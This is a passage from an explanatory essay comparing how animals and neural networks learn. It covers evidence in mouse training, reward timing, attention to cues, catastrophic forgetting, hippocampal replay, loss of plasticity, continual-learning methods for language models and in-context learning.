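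One of Meister's explanations is that the mouse finds the task implausible. In nature, a pattern on one side never means that turning a wheel will produce a drink. Meister argues that if the mouse considers this rule 1,000 times less likely than an ordinary one, it should require evidence 1,000 times stronger, which could take thousands of trials.

That last step needs another assumption. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of a hypothesis after each observation:

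odds after n trials = starting odds × rⁿ

Here r is how many times more probable the observed result is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. If following the rule guarantees a reward and guessing earns one half of the time, r is 2. Ten trials then multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which is enough to overcome the mouse's initial doubt. If the same change took 10,000 trials, each trial would raise the odds by only 0.07%. Implausibility can therefore explain the delay only if the mouse gets almost no evidence from each trial.

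Meister suggests this might be because most of a mouse's brain activity during the task is unrelated to it, and accidental coincidences compete with the real rule. For example, a mouse might happen to itch on the rewarded side three times in a row. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that some mistakes are a form of exploration, because giving the wrong answer is the only way to explore in a two-choice box.

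Meister's other explanation is that different stimuli activate some of the same neurons. Suppose a tone activates neurons 1 and 2, and a light activates neurons 2 and 3. The animal has to go left for the tone and right for the light. Hebbian learning strengthens the connections from neurons 1 and 2 to "left", and from neurons 2 and 3 to "right". The tone then also sends some signal to "right", through neuron 2. With more stimuli that share neurons, these errors accumulate. If each stimulus had its own neuron, one trial per stimulus would be enough. Meister suggests that brains already have such neurons for events that matter to the species, or develop them through long experience, and that a mouse must first develop them for the patterns on the screen.

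Premise 4 therefore needs the qualification that animals learn quickly when they are prepared for the task. In the steering-wheel task, a mouse learns more slowly than a very simple network could. An artificial unit that received the pattern's side as +1 or −1 would need only one correction to choose the right direction every time. The mouse has a harder problem because it must also discover that the side is what matters.

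### The time between rewards

All these comparisons are based on counts of trials or rewards, but the time between them also matters. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (Burke, Taylor and colleagues, 2026), from Vijay Namboodiri's group at the University of California, San Francisco, reports an experiment in which thirsty mice learned that a short tone came before a drop of sugar water. A mouse counted as having learned this when it began to lick after the tone but before the sugar arrived. The last column of the table is the product of the first two.

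| Time between trials | Average trials needed | Approximate total time |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 176 | 88 minutes |
| 1 minute | 94 | 94 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 16.7 | 84 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 8.8 | 88 minutes |
| 1 hour | 3.6 | 216 minutes |

When trials were spaced 30 seconds to ten minutes apart, the total time the mice took to learn was nearly constant, so mice given 20 times as many trials in the same period learned no more. Mice with trials one hour apart learned in fewer trials than any other group, but they needed more than the 1.3 trials that a constant total time would predict.

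The mice with widely spaced trials also had fewer trials per day, which might have kept the sugar more exciting. But mice that got only six trials a day, one minute apart, learned as slowly per trial as mice that got 50. In another group, only half the tones were followed by sugar. These mice needed 45 rewards to learn, about half as many as mice that got sugar every time, so the time between rewards matters rather than the time between tones. Burke and colleagues explain this with a model in which a mouse updates its estimate of how often the tone comes before sugar each time it gets sugar. The longer the time since the last reward, the larger the update.

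The number of trials an animal needs therefore depends on the time between them. Mice can learn the same task in a twentieth as many trials if the experimenter waits longer between trials. In standard network training, the time between examples makes no difference, because the program computes the same correction whether the next example comes a millisecond or a day later. An engineer could make the size of the correction depend on time. Spacing can't fully explain the slow learning in the steering-wheel task, because those mice trained for weeks, while the mice in the tone task learned in about an hour and a half.

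### Knowing which variables matter

Worden explains fast, selective learning by proposing that animals learn metadata as well as data. A bee learns which colours, shapes and scent components are worth noticing and that it can ignore everything else. Someone who learns to recognise a hand learns that its colour doesn't matter, since it may be in a glove, but that it must have exactly four fingers and a thumb.

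Metadata could let a bee learn from very few flowers. Suppose flowers differ in 20 yes-or-no features, which allows about a million kinds of flower, and only two features determine whether there is nectar. A bee that knew which two could learn the rest from four flowers, one for each combination. Specifying the right pair out of 190 possible pairs takes log₂190, or about 7.6 bits, while specifying which of the four combinations have nectar takes only 4 bits. This example supports Worden's claim that there can be more metadata to learn (here, which features matter) than data (which combinations have nectar).

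In *Honey Bee Foraging Decisions Are Shaped by Floral Trait Distinctiveness*, honeybees ignored colour when all the flowers were equally rewarding, preferred one colour when it offered a better reward, and switched when the experimenters reversed the rewards. This doesn't show that bees store metadata separately, because a bee that had only learned how good each colour was would behave in the same way.

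Psychologists had a similar idea long before Worden. Nicholas Mackintosh proposed in 1975 that animals learn which cues deserve attention. In Mackintosh's theory, each cue has its own learning rate, α:

ΔV = θ × α × (λ − V)

V is how strongly the animal associates the cue with the outcome, λ is the strongest association the outcome can support, and θ is a constant. α rises when the cue predicts the outcome better than the other cues present, and falls when it doesn't. An animal could therefore learn a lot about one cue and very little about another from the same event.

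An effect called latent inhibition fits this theory. An animal that has often heard a tone without any reward is later slower to learn that the tone predicts one. Before the tone is first paired with a reward, neither this animal nor one that has never heard the tone associates the two, so the strength of the association can't explain the difference, but a low α can. Burke and colleagues offer another explanation, in which the animal has learned that the tone is common and therefore needs more pairings to conclude that it is related to the reward. In both explanations, the animal has stored something besides the association. Latent inhibition also complicates an experiment that Meister proposes, in which mice would see the patterns for weeks without rewards and should then learn the task faster. The exposure might instead teach them that the patterns don't matter.

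### What a network learns to ignore

Worden argues that large networks learn slowly partly because they don't distinguish data from metadata. But networks learn to ignore irrelevant inputs, because the error-driven rule weakens misleading connections. Suppose an artificial unit predicts nectar from colour (+1 for blue, −1 for red) and leaves (+1 for round, −1 for pointed). Its target is +1 for nectar and −1 for none, and the learning rate is 0.1. If blue flowers have nectar and red ones don't, then after training on many flowers the colour weight is close to 1 and the leaf weight is close to 0.

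Suppose the season changes and only red flowers have nectar. For a red flower with round leaves, the unit predicts −1 when it should predict +1, so the rule lowers the colour weight by 0.2 and raises the leaf weight by 0.2. The unit had stopped using leaves to predict nectar, but the rule still changes the leaf weight as much as the colour weight. Worden's point holds here, even though the rule isn't Hebbian. If leaves had their own learning rate, as in Mackintosh's theory, and it had fallen to a tenth of the rate for colour, the leaf weight would rise by only 0.02.

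A network with a middle layer can develop something similar without a special rule. Suppose each feature has its own middle unit, with a weight u leading into it and a weight w leading out. The feature's total influence is u × w. Under backpropagation, a small step changes this influence by approximately

η × error × x × (u² + w²)

If u and w are both 1 for colour, the last factor is 2. If both are 0.1 for leaves, it is 0.02, so the network learns about leaves a hundred times more slowly. The weights that determine the prediction also determine how fast each feature's influence can change. The effect is weaker if the weights start out large, and in real networks many features share the same units. But this very simple case shows that a network doesn't need a separate store of metadata to learn more about some features than others.

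Worden's example of the hand supports the same conclusion. He suggests that image generators drew hands with seven fingers because they had no information that the number of fingers matters. Current generators usually draw five, and they are also trained networks with no separate store of metadata, so the lack of such a store can't have caused the error.

Animals may not need a separate store either. *Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities through adaptive fine-tuning of learning* (2025) attributes Garcia's result to a single mechanism of association that evolution has tuned to certain kinds of cue and certain delays. On that view, a rat and a network differ in degree, though the difference can be enormous. A rat pup connects taste with illness on its first day of life, while a network that starts from random weights has to learn from its training data that taste is the relevant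 cue.

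## Learning without forgetting, and learning from the prompt

Animals learn throughout their lives, and new learning seldom erases old memories. A rat that learns to avoid a new taste doesn't forget the way to its nest. Engineers usually freeze a language model's weights before releasing it, partly because further training tends to damage abilities the model already has. Fellous and colleagues contrast this with people, who update their memories daily during sleep and hardly disturb the older ones.

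### One shared weight and two tasks

Researchers call the loss of earlier abilities during new training catastrophic forgetting. A single unit is enough to show how it happens. Suppose the unit should give 1 in task A and −1 in task B. One input is active in both tasks and has the weight s. A second input, with weight a, is active only in task A, and a third, with weight b, only in task B. Every active input equals 1, so

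output in task A = s + a

output in task B = s + b

All three weights start at 0. Training on task A alone raises s and a to 0.5 each, which makes the output 1. Training then switches to task B, where the output is 0.5 and should be −1. The error-driven rule lowers s and b by 0.75 each, to −0.25 and −0.75, which solves task B. But the output in task A has dropped from 1 to −0.25 + 0.5 = 0.25.

The unit could have handled both tasks with s = 0, a = 1 and b = −1. Small steps that alternate between the tasks lead to those weights, because task A pushes s up about as much as task B pushes it down. So the forgetting came from the order of the examples. In a large network, most weights serve many tasks at once. This lets the network apply what it learned in one case to similar cases, but it also means that any new learning can disrupt old knowledge.

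Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen first demonstrated catastrophic forgetting in 1989. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes how they used backpropagation to teach a network the 17 single-digit sums that include a 1, such as 4 + 1. Once it had learned them all, they taught it the sums that include a 2. Its accuracy on the old sums fell to 20% within five rounds of the new training, to 1% after ten, and to zero by round 15.

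They also used a network to repeat a memory experiment in which people learned pairs of words, such as "locomotive" and "dishtowel", and then new pairs with the same first words, such as "locomotive" and "banana". McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995), in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, compare the results. People could still recall more than half of the first list once they had stopped improving on the second. The network lost nearly all of the first list before it got any answers right on the second.

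Some of this forgetting is only partial. French notes that a network that gets every old answer wrong can sometimes relearn them very quickly. Animals can also forget what they learned earlier. In one experiment, rats learned to expect food after 40 seconds, then after 8 seconds, then after 40 again. Switching back to 40 seconds took them as long as the earlier switch to 8, as if they had never learned the 40-second interval. Rats that had first learned both intervals together could later switch between them quickly. French thinks a simple network would behave in almost exactly the same way.

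### A fast store and a slow cortex

By 1995, researchers could reduce catastrophic forgetting by making a network's activity patterns for different items overlap less, but the altered networks were worse at applying knowledge about one thing to similar things. McClelland, who had helped lead the group that revived connectionism in the 1980s, and his colleagues used this failure as a clue to how the brain learns. If one network can't store a new fact immediately and also protect its general knowledge, a brain that does both may need two systems.

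Studies of brain damage gave good reason to think that the brain has two learning systems. In the 1950s, surgeons removed most of the hippocampus and some neighbouring tissue from both sides of a patient's brain. The patient, known as H.M., could no longer form lasting memories of events. He had also lost memories from the weeks and months before the operation, but his older ones seemed intact. Patients with this kind of damage can still learn skills through practice, such as tracing a figure seen only in a mirror.

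According to complementary learning systems theory, an event first produces a pattern of activity across the cortex. The hippocampus quickly stores a compressed version of it, using so few neurons that the records of two events barely overlap. The cortex changes only a little. Later, during rest or sleep, the hippocampus reactivates the pattern, and each reactivation changes the cortex slightly more. The new event thus reaches the cortex mixed with many others, like the alternating examples of tasks A and B. Eventually the cortex can produce the memory without the hippocampus. In some patients, memory loss extends back more than 15 years, which suggests this process can be very slow.

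McClelland and colleagues tested the idea with a network that had learned facts about plants and animals over 500 passes through the data. They then taught it that a penguin is a bird that can swim but not fly. When they repeated only the penguin facts, the network learned them quickly but began to treat other animals as swimmers that couldn't fly. When they mixed the penguin facts with the old ones, it learned more slowly but kept the rest of its knowledge almost intact.

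Experiments with rats support the idea that memories move out of the hippocampal system. When researchers damaged this system within a day of an experience, the rats later performed as if they had never had the experience. When researchers waited longer before damaging it, the rats remembered the experience much better. If memories faded without moving, older ones should have been weaker than recent ones.

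This theory, which came from a network's failure, is one of the best examples of using a network to explain something about a brain. It also gives critics of language models a precise objection. A standard transformer has an equivalent of the slow cortex, but it has no part that stores the day's events in lasting connections and trains the rest of the network on them overnight.

### Evidence for replay

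In 1995 the evidence that the hippocampus replays experience was recent. Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton had recorded 50 to 100 neurons at a time in the hippocampus of rats. Neurons that fired together while a rat explored tended to fire together when it slept afterwards, but not when it had slept beforehand. McClelland and colleagues admitted that they had little direct evidence of the hippocampus reactivating patterns in the cortex.

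Later experiments altered replay to test its effect on memory. Much replay occurs during sharp-wave ripples, bursts of activity in the hippocampus that last about a tenth of a second. *Offline ensemble co-reactivation links memories across days* cites a study in which prolonging the ripples improved memory and cutting them short impaired it. Replay also occurs in people. According to *Sleep EEG oscillations and synaptic plasticity in memory consolidation*, electrodes inside the human brain have recorded sequences from waking life being replayed faster during sleep, and stronger, more precise replay predicted better memory the next day.

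If replay prevents forgetting, a sleeping brain should revisit old memories as well as new ones. NIMH's *How the Brain Creates New Memories While Maintaining Old Ones* describes a relevant experiment by Antonio Fernandez-Ruiz, Azahara Oliva and colleagues at Cornell University. Mice sleep with their eyes open, and during non-REM sleep their pupils repeatedly shrink and widen. Neurons linked to new memories were more active when the pupils were small, and neurons linked to old memories were more active when the pupils were large. When the researchers disrupted activity during the small-pupil periods, the mice forgot what they had just learned but remembered what they had learned earlier. Disrupting activity during the large-pupil periods did not harm the new memories.

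Castelli and colleagues, in *Hippocampal Ripple Diversity organises Neuronal Reactivation Dynamics in the Offline Brain*, found a similar mixture. One type of ripple reactivates recent experiences, while another shifts from older experiences to newer ones. Both results fit the theory's requirement that the cortex receive old and new material in turn, although neither study tested whether the old memories would have decayed without being reactivated.

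The link between ripples and replay is looser than researchers once assumed. In *Replay without sharp wave ripples in a spatial memory task*, Widloski and Foster (2025) recorded replay in rats without ripples, so an experiment that blocks ripples doesn't block all replay. Replay also happens during waking rest. In *Constricted pupil states index neural replay during wakeful rest in humans*, Dash, Claudino and colleagues (2026) followed 25 people who practised a sequence of movements with short breaks. People whose brains replayed the sequence more often during the breaks improved more over them. This is only a correlation, and quick learners might simply replay more.

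The theory's division of labour is also too simple. *Hebbian plasticity in parallel synaptic pathways* explains that the cortex can absorb new material rapidly when it fits something the animal already knows, and that some memories may depend on the hippocampus for life. In *Evidence for complementary learning systems within the hippocampus*, Singh and Schapiro (2026) add that people can pick up regularities within minutes, such as which shapes tend to appear together. The cortex in the original theory learns too slowly to do this.

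Singh and Schapiro propose that the hippocampus has a fast pathway that stores events separately and a somewhat slower one that learns what they have in common. A patient with damage to part of the fast pathway could still learn such regularities, while patients with wider damage performed at or near chance on similar tasks. One patient is weak evidence, but the proposal keeps the central idea that fast storage and general knowledge need different kinds of connection.

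### Networks that stop learning

A network can also lose its ability to learn anything new, which is a different failure from forgetting. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) gave networks a long series of easy tasks. In each task, the network had to tell apart a new pair of picture types, such as cats and houses. The 1,000 types made about half a million pairs, so the tasks didn't run out, and they didn't get harder. Early in the series, the networks classified up to 88% of new pictures correctly. By the 2,000th task, networks trained in the standard way did about as well as a network with no middle layers, or worse.

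In another test, the researchers trained a network on five kinds of picture and added five more at a time until there were 100. The network ended up 5% less accurate than one trained from scratch on all 100. Forgetting couldn't explain the gap, because the old pictures stayed in the training data. The performance of a simulated walking robot improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, although its surroundings hadn't changed. Most of the units in its network had become inactive.

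Dohare and colleagues largely solved the problem with a method they call continual backpropagation, which resets a tiny share of the least-used units to random weights at every step. A penalty that kept the weights small also helped in many cases. Loss of plasticity therefore comes from the usual training method, not from neural networks in general. Repeating the experiments with a large language model would have been far too expensive, and how much plasticity such models lose is uncertain. Animals lose some plasticity too. Few adults who learn a new language acquire a native accent, for example, but adults can still learn.

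### Continual learning in 2026

In the example with tasks A and B, the unit would have forgotten nothing if training on task B had changed only b. With s fixed at 0.5, b would have gone to −1.5, making the output −1 in task B and leaving the output of 1 in task A unchanged. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) applies this idea to language models with a memory layer, which has very many slots but uses only a few for any token. When the model learns a new fact, training changes only the slots that the fact activates much more than ordinary text does.

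The researchers taught models new facts in three ways and then tested them on general-knowledge questions. Scores fell by 89% after ordinary training of all the weights and by 71% after LoRA, a popular method that trains a small set of added weights. They fell by only 11% after the sparse method, which taught the new facts equally well. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) added memory layers to models that had been pretrained without them. These models also adapted quickly with little forgetting, but the best way to choose the slots depended on the task.

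Other researchers let different parts of a network change at different speeds. *Nested Learning* (2025) replaces the division into short-term and long-term memory with a range of update rates. The resulting models did well on tests that included learning a new language and answering questions about unfamiliar texts. *Memory for Large Language Models* (2026) traces the approach to older networks with fast weights for recent patterns and slow weights for stable knowledge. The approach resembles complementary learning systems theory, but these networks can have many speeds and no replay, whereas the theory usually has two speeds and a replay process.

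*Learning, Fast and Slow: Towards LLMs That Adapt Continually* (2026) uses the prompt for fast learning. A program rewrites the prompt in response to written feedback, while reinforcement learning slowly changes the model's weights. On reasoning tasks, this combination needed up to three times fewer examples than reinforcement learning alone and reached a higher final score. The model's predictions also drifted up to 70% less from those of the original model. When the task kept changing, the combined method continued to learn each new one, while reinforcement learning alone stalled.

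In November 2026, Jiajun Fan and colleagues reported that a language model could edit its own weights. *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights* (Faisal, 2026) describes how a model with 27 billion parameters studied its wrong answers to mathematics problems. It found a pattern of internal activity that distinguished the answers it had finished from those that had run out of space, and edited its weights to weaken that pattern. Its accuracy on 490 new problems rose by 6.6 percentage points, or about 32 problems. In another test, the researchers deliberately damaged a model and had it repair itself (Downes, 2026, *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*). This is learning after release, but it is closer to correcting a bad habit than to remembering recent events.

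These methods have made catastrophic forgetting a much weaker objection to networks in general. But most of the published tests involve a set of facts or a short series of tasks, and none trains a model on anything like years of varied experience.

Downes still describes freezing as the normal practice. The reasons for it are commercial as well as technical. Patel points out in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that a company can spread the cost of one training run over billions of sessions. If each customer's copy learned separately, the company would have to store and test every copy. Instead, companies release new models from time to time and have the current ones save written notes. A chatbot can save facts about a user, and a coding agent can record what it tried and what failed. The software later adds the relevant notes to the prompt.

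H.M. and patients like him improved with practice but couldn't remember practising. A model with written memory has the opposite problem, because it can look up exactly what it did last week, but its weights haven't changed, so it keeps only as much of a skill as someone can put into words. Notes do have advantages over an animal's memory, because they don't fade and agents can share them.

### How a prompt can teach a rule

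In-context learning is the strongest reply to the objection that networks learn slowly, because a model can often pick up a rule from a few examples in its prompt.

Suppose a prompt gives two examples of an unknown rule, in which the inputs (1, 0) have the answer 2 and the inputs (0, 1) have the answer −1. The prompt then asks for the answer to (1, 1). An untrained unit with two weights could learn the rule by the error-driven method. With a learning rate of 1, the first example sets its first weight to 2, the second example sets its second weight to −1, and its output for (1, 1) is 2 − 1 = 1.

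A simple form of attention gets the same result without changing a stored weight. It scores each example by multiplying its inputs by the corresponding inputs in the question and adding the products. Here both scores are 1. It then adds up the examples' answers, each multiplied by its score:

2 × 1 + (−1) × 1 = 1

The weights don't change, but the scores and answers have the same effect as changing them would. With more complicated examples, one such step gives only a rough answer, and further layers can improve it as further rounds of training would. Von Oswald and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, trained small, simplified transformers on many problems of this type and found that they learned to work almost exactly this way. It is less clear whether large language models do the same with ordinary text. The examples in a prompt may sometimes only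 indicate which familiar task the user has in mind.

Pretraining supplied the fixed weights. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 described pretraining as an outer loop and in-context learning as an inner loop. These correspond closely to Zador's loops of evolution and lifetime learning. On this view, critics who compare pretraining with childhood should instead compare how a child learns with how a model learns from its prompt.

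Slow training can make a network a fast learner. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018), in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, gave a network with loops a version of Harlow's two-object problems. After training it for a long time, they fixed its weights and gave it new objects. It guessed on the first trial and then chose correctly, as Harlow's experienced monkeys did. Since its weights could no longer change, the network kept the result of the first trial in its activity.

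### Comparisons with human learning

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, compared people and a network on a made-up language. Participants saw examples, such as "dax" for a red circle and "dax fep" for three red circles, and then had to interpret new combinations of the words. The 25 participants were right 81% of the time. A transformer trained on a long series of other made-up languages, each with its own rules, was right 82% of the time, with its weights fixed during the test.

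The network also made some of the same mistakes as people, such as matching each word with exactly one symbol. But Lake and Baroni had put such mistakes into its training, which weakens the evidence that it shares a mechanism with people. The network's success counters an old criticism that networks can't combine familiar parts according to a new rule. However, it failed completely on tests that required longer outputs than any in its training, so it had learned how to learn languages from only one family.

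*Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks* (Russin, Pavlick and Frank, 2025) compares how the order of examples affects learning in people and networks. People learn a task with a simple rule better when related examples are grouped, but often learn a task without one better when the examples are mixed. Networks that could learn both in context and by changing their weights showed the same pattern. Grouping helped when the network could work out the rule in context. When it had to change its weights, grouping made it forget the earlier groups, and mixing worked better.

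They also found a trade-off between speed and retention. A network that quickly solved a task in context made few errors, so error-driven training changed its weights less and they retained less of the task. People show a similar trade-off when they hold the answers in working memory, the small store that holds a phone number while someone dials it.

This comparison suggests that the prompt is closer to working memory than to a lifetime of experience. A prompt can hold far more than human working memory, but not everything a child hears growing up. Several leading models accept prompts of a million tokens, or roughly 770,000 words. At the rates Frank gives, a child hears that many words in three weeks to eight months.

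### Whether learning from a prompt is like animal learning

Like animal learning, in-context learning can work after one or two examples, but it doesn't outlast the conversation unless a person or program saves what the model learned. By contrast, a rat that has been ill once after tasting a food can avoid that taste weeks later, and its hippocampus can store a memory of a place after a single visit by changing its synapses.

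In-context learning also builds up less well than animal learning. A model can use the result of one attempt in the next, and an agent can do so over a long task. But according to the 2026 paper on fast and slow learning, prompts alone usually can't match the improvement from changing the weights. A person who has translated a thousand sentences from a new language is quicker and surer than someone who has just read the grammar book. A frozen model given the same book at the start of every session gets no better at using it unless its notes also improve.

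How far from its training data a model can learn this way depends on the skill. Google's technical report *Gemini 1.5* (2024) describes a test with Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the internet. Given a grammar book, a word list and some example sentences in its prompt, the model learned to translate English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material. Aycock and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, found that most of the benefit came from the translated examples and little from the grammar explanations. Even so, few people could learn to translate a language from any such material in a few minutes.

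The model was new to Kalamang but could already translate other languages. Lake and Baroni's network likewise handled new words and rules but failed at new lengths. The tasks Patel cites, such as controlling robots, are at the other extreme, and a few examples in a prompt aren't enough to learn them. Animals have similar limits. The mice needed 10,000 trials to learn to turn a steering wheel. Unlike the models, though, they eventually learned the task through their own experience, without anyone retraining them on everything else they knew.
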